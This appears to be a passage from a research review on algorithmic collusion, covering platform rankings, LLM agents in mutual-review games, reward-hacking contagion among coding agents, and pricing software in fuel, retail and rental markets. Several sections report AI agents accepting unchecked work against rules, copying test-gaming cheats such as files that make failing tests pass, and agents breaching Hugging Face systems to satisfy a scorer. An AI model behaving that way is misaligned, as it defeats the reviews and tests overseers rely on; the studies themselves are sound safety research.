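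A platform's algorithm can help sellers collude. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021) simulated a platform that learned which products to feature to maximize its profit. According to Courthoud's summary, a platform that took a share of the sellers' profits punished undercutting. Sellers would then not need to punish each other, because a seller that cut its price would lose visibility. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) found that recommendations designed to maximize sellers' profits strengthened collusion among Q-learning sellers, while recommendations designed to maximize demand made them compete.

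Ranking can also raise prices when nobody is colluding. *Price Competition Under Platform-Mediated Search* (2024) models one-shot competition and shows that a platform earns more if it ranks sellers by their ratings instead of their prices, partly because sellers then compete less on price.

### Platform and sellers against the buyer

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) examined whether a platform and its sellers could learn to jointly exploit a buyer's agent. The simulation had six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent. The platform chose how much weight its ranking gave to sellers' payments versus quality, and it could also award badges and add decoy products. Sellers chose how much to bid for prominence and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the agent, but they did not choose their prices.

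The platform and the sellers used Q-learning. Affonso ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds for each setup and measured consumer surplus, defined as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; ranking by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

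The combined loss was more than twice the 17.4 percent expected from adding the two separate effects, because the ranking changes the effect of the sellers' tactics. When the platform ranks by quality, better sellers earn higher margins and can afford more tailoring, which steers the agent toward good products. But weak sellers can buy the top positions when payments count heavily in the ranking. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

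Affonso also fixed the weight of payments in the ranking and let only the sellers learn. Their learning helped buyers at every weight from 0 to 67 percent, but it reduced consumer surplus by 69.2 percent when payments alone decided the ranking. He describes this as an on-off switch, but he tested no weights between 67 and 100 percent, so the harm could build up gradually in that range.

This is probably not collusion. Affonso explains that the platform and the sellers don't observe each other's strategies or base their behavior on them. Each side does what is profitable, and neither relies on threats or promises to maintain the arrangement. Even when the sellers were not learning, the platform caused almost three quarters of the total harm. This looks more like a conflict of interest, because the platform is supposed to help buyers choose but takes money from sellers to influence the choice.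 An investigator would find no agreement and no punishment for deviating from one, but a rule limiting the role of payments in rankings could prevent most of the harm.

The size of the harm is also uncertain because the shopping agent is a formula, not a language model. Affonso set its biases to match published measurements, including one in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a page 77 percent of the time. In his simulation, the agent's preference for certain positions reduced consumer surplus by 29.4 percent on its own. Without that preference, sellers' tailoring made buyers better off. But the leading models in Magentic Marketplace chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list, and Wadi and Ma found that position matters less when agents reason more. Buyers whose agents are less influenced by position would probably lose less than Affonso's results suggest.

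These biases are easy to measure before a marketplace opens. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* proposes that developers publish profiles of how strongly each shopping model responds to price, position and endorsements. An operator could run similar tests with its own listings, changing one seller's price or the order of the offers, to estimate how much trade a seller would win by undercutting the others.

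## Experiments on collusion in shared work

Agents can also collude on tasks that don't involve setting prices. For example, a firm may have two AI agents check each other's work, and both may earn more by approving it unchecked. If they do this, the firm loses the protection it was counting on.

### A rule that agents cannot follow

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game in which two language-model agents work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, the agents do separate tasks, such as deciding whether a short program meets its specification, then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. They may accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. But Luo, Fu and colleagues explain in *PROVE* (2026) that the logs typically run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, and the agents can exchange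 only about 1,000. The agents can therefore follow the rule only by rejecting all of each other's work.

The reward pulls them the other way. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work. In the runs of Luo and colleagues, agents did their tasks correctly about 87 percent of the time, so an agent that accepted without the log was usually right. At that rate, each agent can expect the following number of points per episode:

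| | Other agent accepts | Other agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Agent rejects | 10.0 | 2.6 |

Accepting earns 7.4 points more, whatever the other agent does. The agents are also told to follow the rule, and in the first episode they do. But after each episode they learn whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private note to keep for later. Agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, broke the rule after an average of two rejections that turned out to be wrong. One wrote that it "shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". By the sixth episode, every agent had accepted work without the log.

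An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94 percent of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to relax the rule, while in others one agent first relaxed it privately. When Luo and colleagues rescored the original runs on ten task sequences, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, both made by Google.

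The harm this does is harder to judge. The Qwen agents accepted faulty work in 10.5 percent of their verdicts. Agents that obeyed the rule would have accepted no faulty work, but they would also have rejected all the correct work, so they would have been of little use to a firm.

### What keeps the collusion going

Cahyono tested what sustains this collusion once it has formed, using three models and shorter conversations. Each pair of agents played until both had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono saved 15 of these histories per model and resumed each with one change. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

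| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, agents lose past chat | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, agents lose all memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
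| New agent replaces one of the pair, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| New agents replace both, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Collusion started only in pairs that received a reward. But most of these pairs kept colluding after learning that the reward had stopped, including those that had begun with an open agreement. Even GPT-6-Luna, whose collusion rate dropped to 56 percent, colluded less in only 8 of its 15 histories.

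The unexplained penalty also had little effect. If the agents' work was about as reliable as Qwen's, accepting gained them 7.4 points and lost them 10, so they should have stopped. Garra's pricing agents did respond to unexplained penalties, so four episodes may have been too few for Cahyono's agents to learn from. An audit message naming the violation worked well on GPT-6-Luna but much less well on the other two models.

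Only a complete loss of memory ended the collusion in every history. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost its past chat, but DeepSeek kept colluding after losing any single part of its memory. In a small test with five histories, GPT-6-Luna could remember only its last five episodes. Its collusion declined as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and stopped by the fourth episode after the reward ended.

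When the reward was stopped, replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion because the newcomer always rejected. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept, and collusion often re-formed within five episodes. It also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, colluded much less with an unfamiliar partner until they had retrained.

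Collusion fell immediately once agents were able to follow the rule. Cahyono lifted the character limit, told the agents that complete logs could now get through, and planted faulty work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. However, a larger channel may not be enough unless agents are also told that complete logs can get through. In runs where Luo and colleagues let agents send full logs from the start, Qwen agents often failed to send them, and accepted work without a complete log in 35 percent of verdicts, even by a lenient check of what had arrived.

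Cahyono's results may overstate how persistent this collusion is, because the histories come only from pairs that colluded within ten episodes. The results also depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, a notice that the reward had stopped nearly ended their collusion, leaving 1 collusive episode in 25. A trial in a pricing market was inconclusive because new sellers also started with high prices, so there was no competitive behavior to return to.

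### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also learn from each other that a rule is safe to break. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited code tailored to the tests. Unlike the agents in the joint-task game, these agents had an honest option, which was to report that the task was impossible.

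Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. The example may have encouraged cheating by suggesting it was permitted and by showing how to do it.

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. After an honest teammate warned the others about the faulty test, 20 percent cheated if the record carried no labels, but 82 percent did if it showed the cheat as accepted.

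Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label marked any code as accepted. Forty-four percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. But on another problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so visible cheating does not always spread.

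The tendency to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat carried over to new problems mainly within the same conversation. There, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 percent if it had seen an empty record.

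The choice of model matters, but its maker is a poor guide to whether it will cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite ranking with a different cheat, a file that makes failing tests appear to pass. After seeing ten programs from an agent that had learned this trick, Claude Opus 4.7 used it 85 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used it less than 1 percent of the time.

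The assumptions of Hu and colleagues also help explain why cheats spread more easily on hard tasks. Suppose each agent sees *k* programs that passed, copies a cheat with probability *a* if one of them contains it, and solves the task honestly with probability *s*. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of passing programs by about

k × a / s

With five examples and a 10 percent chance of copying, the share of cheats grows by two thirds per round if agents can solve 30 percent of tasks honestly, but shrinks by almost half if they can solve 90 percent. In Vaid's experiments, no honest program can pass, so every accepted example is a cheat.

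A cheat also spread through a larger group without anyone planting it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grading program, and a trick for exploiting it spread through the group's shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing others, boycotting or complaining.

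Examples can also encourage compliance. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested purchasing agents, each acting alone, under an environmental rule that nearly doubled the price of a purchase. When the fine for breaking the rule was small and unlikely, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the time after learning that another company had paid a fine. News that another agent had escaped an audit clearly reduced compliance in only two of twelve models. Mentioning a small fine could also reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded rule with no stated penalty, but obeyed only 34 percent of the time when it learned that the penalty was small and unlikely.

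### Coalitions within a team

Copying a cheat is not in itself collusion, because each agent can pass the tests without anyone's help. Coalitions are closer to collusion, because some members of a team gain at the expense of the others. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a private channel leads to such coalitions. In one of its simulations, agents on a software team divided up tasks that differed in cost and priority. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel but did not suggest using it against the others.

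Across 19 models, another language model rated conversations as more collusive with the channel than without it, by an average of about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5. But the channel did not measurably help the pair do better than their teammates. Eleven of the 19 models showed some gain, about as many as expected by chance. Some of the suspicious talk may have been ordinary teamwork. In one private message the researchers use as an example, an agent suggests, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!"

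GPT-4.1 mini showed a gain in a larger test of 50 paired runs, but Nakamura and colleagues chose it for this test because it had shown a large gain in the first. A private channel therefore seems a weaker warning sign in teams than in markets, where sellers quickly used one to agree on price floors.

Agents explicitly instructed to favor their coalition were more successful, especially if one of them controlled supplies that others needed. Publishing suspicious private messages to the whole team reduced such a coalition's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

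### Where the comparison with a cartel breaks down

An operator can check shared work for five features before launch. Four of them have at least a loose counterpart on the economists' checklist or in the theory behind it.

| Feature | Closest counterpart among sellers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that agents cannot satisfy | None | Sellers can obey a ban on collusion by competing |
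| Mutual review | Repeated contact | An agent may keep approving work even if its partner does not |
| Reward that usually favors approval | Profit from a high price | Neither agent gains by breaking ranks |
| Lasting memory | Remembering and punishing price cuts | Memory preserves a habit, even with a new partner |
| Visible precedents | Visible prices | A visible cheat shows others how to break the rule |

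The biggest difference between a cartel and the joint-task game is that cartel members are tempted to cheat on each other. In the game, an agent that stops accepting immediately loses 7.4 points, so even an agent with no concern for the future would keep accepting. Because the pair needs no patience, punishment or monitoring to sustain the arrangement, most of the usual checklist for collusion is little help in predicting it.

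The agents also showed little loyalty. In a small test, Cahyono asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log, with a penalty for the partner if it had not. They answered truthfully all 60 times. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong, they accepted the work in only 2 of 27 cases. Under a strict definition, collusion is sustained by each agent's response to the other, but the persistence that Cahyono found looks more like two agents with the same bad habit.

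The evidence is strongest for the effects of memory, reward and visible precedents, because the experimenters varied each of these separately. It is weaker for mutual review, because they did not compare it with one-way review, and the reward would tempt a one-way reviewer just as much.

Impossible tasks may also lead to collusion outside these games. Luo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents in an OpenAI security test used a package repository as a message board and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The evaluation group METR investigated and found that the agents were trying to make the scoring program pass tasks that could not be solved.

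The reward problem can get worse as agents improve, because an agent gains more by approving work unchecked when that work is more often correct. Luo and colleagues calculate that if a fraction *p* of the work is correct, removing this incentive requires an extra penalty for accepting faulty work of at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p) times the ordinary reward. This minimum is about 11 times the reward when 87 percent of the work is correct and 196 times when 99 percent is correct.

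Training Qwen agents with a reward that depended on whether the log had arrived cut collusion from 65 to 1 percent of episodes. The trained agents also resisted colluding with untrained partners, but all the tests used the same game.

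## Field evidence from pricing software already in use

Firms have let software set prices for years, but economists have studied almost no pricing software that runs on language models. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that firms had started using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist. The field evidence comes mostly from older programs used by gas stations, online shops and landlords. Some learn from past sales, while others follow fixed rules such as charging a cent less than the cheapest rival. But features such as repricing speed, or a vendor that serves several rivals, could affect collusion whatever kind of program sets the price.

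### Gas stations in Germany

German gas stations must report each price change to a public authority within a minute, and comparison websites then display the new price, so every station can see a rival's price cut almost at once. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

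Stations don't announce that they use such software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They measured how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

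Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for example because they face more competition. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, but did not raise them at stations without local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent. If the software had only helped stations predict demand or track costs, stations without competitors should have gained too.

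A 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues looks more closely at areas with two gas stations. After both stations adopted pricing software, each was more likely to respond to the other's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Margins began to rise only about a year later. A fixed price-matching rule should have raised margins sooner, so the delay suggests that the programs learned that undercutting was unprofitable.

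The weakest part of the study is how it infers adoption. A brand's head office might have changed its pricing policy without buying new software, which could change the habits of many of its stations at once. Using the brand's other stations to predict adoption would not rule this out. The biggest effect also comes from few markets, since only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station areas in the draft ended up with two adopters. However, the estimated increase where both stations adopted was still 38 percent in the draft, which used three pricing habits instead of four.

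It is also unclear which software the stations used. A trade magazine reported in 2017 that a program from the Danish company a2i Systems was available in Germany, and Harrington (2024) writes that stations there widely adopted it. But a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in the German market. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the stations' programs learned separately to keep prices high or a single vendor advised both stations. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of gasoline pricing software to find out.

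### When one seller reprices faster

Online shops can differ widely in how often they change their prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) recorded hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American retailers for about a year and a half. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday.

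The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after one weekly retailer changed a price, the two fastest changed their own prices for the same product 13 and 34 percent more often than they otherwise would have. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

When sellers change their prices at different speeds, all of their prices can rise without collusion. Suppose that in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, one seller sets its price once a week and the other can change its price every hour. If the slow seller cuts its price, the fast one soon cuts its price too, so the slow seller wins few customers. The fast seller also charges somewhat more when the slow one raises its price, so the slow seller loses fewer customers than it would if its rival's price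 did not change.

The fast seller behaves like the short-sighted seller who faced a patient one in the earlier example, so prices are again about 1.65 for the slow seller and 1.55 for the fast one. Profits rise from 0.223 each under competition to about 0.237 for the slow seller and 0.300 for the fast one, which gives a collusion index of about 0.40. Someone who looked only at profits could mistake this for partial collusion.

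Brown and MacKay estimate that pricing technology raised average prices at the five retailers by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent. They derived these figures from a model fitted to prices and market shares, without comparing prices before and after a retailer sped up its pricing. The 30 percent price gap does not measure the technology's effect, because shoppers may prefer some retailers for reasons unrelated to pricing technology.

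The German study found no increase in margins when only one of two stations adopted software, which seems to contradict the theory. But in the draft, the average response time at stations where it changed sharply fell only from 64 minutes to 54, a far smaller change than the difference between hourly and weekly repricing.

Sellers that use the same vendor can choose different repricing speeds. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown point out that one vendor charged $249 a month for repricing within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly repricing. A marketplace operator that wants to avoid this effect would need to check how quickly each seller can respond, as well as which software it uses.

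Competition may also weaken when one seller knows less about its rivals' prices. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies a gasoline market where an antitrust settlement ended one firm's access to detailed data on its rivals' prices, after which competition weakened. The paper's explanation is that a firm that can't follow its rivals' prices closely is in effect committed to its own, much like the slow seller in the example. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, hiding rivals' prices from one language model lowered prices. Unequal access to data can therefore either weaken or strengthen competition.

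### Repricing tools on Amazon

On Amazon, sellers of the same product share one product page, and most purchases go to the offer Amazon features there, usually one of the cheapest. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied sellers that use automatic repricing tools. After a seller started using one, its prices fell by 17 percent and market prices fell by almost 10 percent.

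Most of these tools undercut the cheapest rival. This works well against sellers who rarely change their prices, but two undercutting tools will drive each other's prices down toward cost. Vendors therefore added a resetting option, which raises the price again at certain times or when it reaches a floor.

Suppose two sellers each have a cost of $10 and use pricing tools that undercut each other by a cent. The first seller's tool also resets its price to $20 whenever the price falls to $14. After each reset, the second seller's tool jumps to $19.99 and the slow decline begins again, so the price never gets close to $10. The second seller may only have wanted to be the cheapest, but its tool also raises its price whenever the first seller's tool does.

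When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, its rivals' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Sellers choose when to adopt it, so other changes in the market could explain some of the increase. The repricing company's system sometimes missed scheduled resets because it was overloaded, mostly by activity on unrelated products, and this allows a cleaner comparison. The featured price was about 2 percent higher on days when a reset went ahead than on days when the system missed one.

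These price cycles were still rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. So far, the tools may have lowered prices more often than they raised them. But in Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, and prices could rise considerably if more sellers started resetting their prices and the available tools stayed the same.

In a lawsuit filed in September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict which price increases other online stores would match. Amazon allegedly made those increases, kept its prices high once the other stores had followed, and earned more than $1 billion in extra profit. Amazon says that the FTC misrepresents the tool, that the tool was meant to stop price matching from leading to unsustainably low prices, and that the company abandoned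 it years ago. A federal judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2024 and later scheduled the trial for February 2027, so the allegation remains unproven.

Collusion could lower prices when software sets advertising bids as well as prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) combines simulations with Amazon data and finds that learning programs can coordinate on lower advertising bids when shoppers have high search costs. This reduces sellers' costs, and sellers may pass some of the savings on to buyers. The platform, rather than buyers, could lose from this coordination.

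### One vendor for many rivals

Sellers that use separate programs have to arrive at the same high price on their own, but a vendor that advises several competing sellers can calculate which prices would earn them the most together. The sellers' programs then don't need to learn anything about each other. When one client raises its price, some of its customers move to other clients. The first client would count these customers as a loss, but the vendor can count the profit they bring to the others.

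The next table applies this to Lee's four-seller market, assuming that the vendor maximizes its clients' joint profit and every other seller maximizes its own profit.

| Clients | Clients' price | Other sellers' price | Profit per client | Profit per other seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.33 | – | 0.082 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 0.112 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 2.05 | – | 0.201 | – |

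The clients' price rises by only 0.10 when two sellers share a vendor, but by another 0.46 when the fourth seller joins the other three. The danger therefore depends heavily on the share of sellers a vendor advises, and in this example it is much greater with all four than with three.

Sellers outside the arrangement earn more than the clients, but a client that left would earn less than before if the vendor then adjusted its advice to the others. With four clients, its profit would fall from 0.201 to 0.159. The greater threat to high prices is a client that stays but ignores the advice and undercuts the others. A vendor can therefore coordinate its clients on a price without removing their temptation to undercut it. To prevent undercutting, it needs clients that accept its recommendations automatically, or a way to detect and respond to those that don't.

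### Apartment rents

American landlords have used pricing software long enough for economists to test whether a shared vendor matters. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, combined rents and occupancy rates from 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019 with their own records of which management companies used which software. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used pricing software. Until late 2017, RealPage's YieldStar and its competitor LRO dominated the market.

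The software helped renters during the recession of 2008 to 2010, when buildings that used it lowered their rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery from 2014 to 2016, buildings with the software charged more and had more empty apartments. The software could have produced both patterns merely by responding faster to demand.

Calder-Wang and Kim therefore also compared neighborhoods. Buildings charged more and had lower occupancy where more neighboring buildings used the same program. If the software only responded faster to demand, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as more buildings adopt it. The number of neighbors using the other program made no clear difference. Higher costs could also raise rents and lower occupancy, so they estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings and tested which kind of landlord behavior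 fit the data better.

The data fit the assumption that users of the same program maximized their joint profit better than the assumption that each maximized its own. This was true of each program separately, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. After RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, the same test on the combined group of users gave no clear result. RealPage says it kept the two programs' databases separate. Common ownership of the software may therefore matter less than whether the same system sets the prices.

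The study estimates that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each apartment in 2019. For the about 4.2 million apartments that used the software, this comes to almost $1.3 billion a year, slightly less than the $1.5 billion the study reports. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It estimated $70 a month per apartment and $3.8 billion in total for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary from a housing advocacy group. The two annual totals imply similar numbers of apartments, so most of the gap comes from the higher estimate of the rent increase per apartment.

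One possible reason for a small effect is that apartment buildings are often nearly full. In an article published by PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that coordination adds little when buildings are full, because full buildings already compete weakly. They can't take in many renters who leave a more expensive rival. The article expects similar conditions in other markets with fixed capacity, including cloud computing, so the same could be true of API markets when computing power is scarce.

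Pooling data could also change rents without collusion, because landlords who know more about demand may set different prices even if each acts alone. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes separating the two effects by working out which rents could result from better information alone, under any plausible costs, and which would require landlords to punish each other for undercutting.

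### The RealPage settlement

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, accusing it of reducing competition among landlords. Landlords did not have to follow the software's daily price suggestions, but critics objected that the suggestions drew on a large store of confidential data (Fortune, 2025). According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, the plaintiffs also alleged that the software had features that limited rent decreases, and that RealPage held meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information. If so, RealPage did more than suggest prices, and the limits on decreases could have discouraged landlords from undercutting each other.

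RealPage and the Justice Department reached a settlement in November 2025. A court filing by the Justice Department (2025) explains its main limits on data:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use nonpublic data from competing properties, with limited exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.

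REBusinessOnline reports that the models are not allowed to estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state. This restriction should make it harder to tailor recommendations to landlords competing in one neighborhood. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in May 2026, although its summary calls the approval preliminary. In July, Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reported a final consent judgment against LivCor, one of the landlords in the case.

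The settlement restricts what the vendor knows but doesn't limit how many rivals it can advise. In the four-seller example, the vendor needs to know how customers switch between sellers, which it might learn from old or public data. The restrictions should make it harder to detect undercutting and adjust to local conditions, but a vendor with many clients could still recommend high prices to all of them.

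### Laws on common pricing algorithms

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that some states have begun to regulate pricing algorithms, especially those that competitors use jointly. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. It prohibits using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price. The law therefore addresses both the shared vendor and the pressure that could stop clients from undercutting. New York's 2025 law on residential rents focuses on software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents.

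Such laws are poorly suited to sellers that use separate programs and never agree on anything. An article in The Sling, an antitrust publication, argues that Amazon sellers can align their prices without a common program because their tools use similar strategies. A price that changes every 15 minutes, for example, suggests to rivals that the seller uses a repricing tool. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that courts could treat algorithmic tacit collusion as a tacit agreement and then order firms to stop using a particular kind of algorithm, without the courts having to set prices. This approach would focus on how the software responds to rivals instead of who supplies it.

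### What field data can and cannot show

Simulations tend to simplify features of real markets such as buyers who can go elsewhere, costs that change and competitors that can enter. High prices that persist under these conditions are therefore more worrying than high prices in a simulation. But researchers can measure only part of what happens in a real market. Calder-Wang and Kim had occupancy data, so they could check whether higher rents came with more empty apartments. Assad and colleagues had no data on how much gasoline each station sold, which makes it harder to test how the stations were competing.

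Researchers also can't tell from prices alone what a seller intended or what rule its software followed. In a simulation, they can force one program to cut its price and run the same market again. In the field, they usually have to wait for an accident such as the overloaded repricing system. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the rental software, so they could test whether rents looked coordinated but couldn't examine how the software produced them.

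The programs in these studies did not exchange messages, so the results can't be used to estimate how much a message channel would raise prices in a real market. They are also only indirect evidence about shared base models. Two agents built on the same model may make similar choices, as clients of the same vendor do, but the model's supplier does not normally calculate which prices would maximize the agents' joint profit.

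## What can be observed in today's agent marketplaces and API markets

Outsiders can check for features such as visible prices, quick reactions and shared base models much more easily in some agent ecosystems than in others. Anyone can look up what 30 companies charge for the same AI model, but offers between two companies' agents usually stay private.

### Agent marketplaces and shopping agents

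Anthropic could see almost everything in Project Deal, its office market for employees' belongings. In the run that counted, 69 agents listed more than 500 items and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 during a week in December 2025, without anyone approving the deals. The agents haggled in Slack, so the company could read every offer, and it knew which model each agent ran on.

Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each gap was about a fifth of the $12 median price. Yet participants rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run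 and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them.

Buyers who don't notice losing a fifth of the price because their agent is weaker may also not notice losing as much to a cartel. Anthropic could measure the loss because it had comparison runs, which ordinary buyers don't have.

Project Deal did not test for collusion and was poorly suited to studying it. People sold personal belongings, so few sellers would have offered the same thing, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive. All the agents were Claude models, so the experiment can't show how mixing agents from different developers affects collusion.

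Commercial use looks more cautious. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) heard from a selection of companies, including online marketplaces, insurers and startups. Few had deliberately connected several agents. Agents that dealt with customers mostly did narrow jobs, such as answering questions from a handbook. Consumers' own agents were starting to use the companies' services. When a shopper's agent deals with one company's agent, rival sellers' agents have no obvious way to message each other, though they may still be able to watch each other's prices.

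Reid and colleagues think the technical barrier to deploying an agent is low, but newcomers must also win customers to threaten a cartel. They describe agents' identities as transient. Transient identities make it harder for a seller to recognize a rival that has undercut it before, but they also make it harder for buyers to hold a dishonest seller to account.

Public registries are meant to give agents lasting identities. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities in August 2026 under EIP-8004, a standard that links an agent's blockchain identity to its capabilities and reputation. One blockchain, BNB Smart Chain, held 62 percent of the identities but only 2 percent of the feedback records, or about one record for every 20 agents. The number of registered agents is therefore a poor guide to how many have a reputation that rivals or customers could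 use.

Several companies have published protocols for agents' payments. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists x402 from Coinbase, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs, the Agent Payments Protocol from Google and the Trusted Agent Protocol from Visa. These protocols standardize how an agent pays, but they don't show how many sellers compete for its purchase. Outsiders can measure payments on a large scale only for x402, because it records them on public blockchains.

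### Automated negotiation

When a buyer's agent bargains privately with a supplier's agent, the two companies may hold the only records. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by who makes the rules. If several organizations agree on a common framework, they can set up shared logs and identity checks. On the open internet, there may be no such framework and no complete record of who offered what to whom.

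Companies can now buy ready-made agents or have one tailored to them, so two competitors may get their agents from the same supplier. That supplier might be able to see offers the competitors hide from each other, much like a shared pricing vendor. An outsider would need the contracts or the supplier's logs to find out whether it can.

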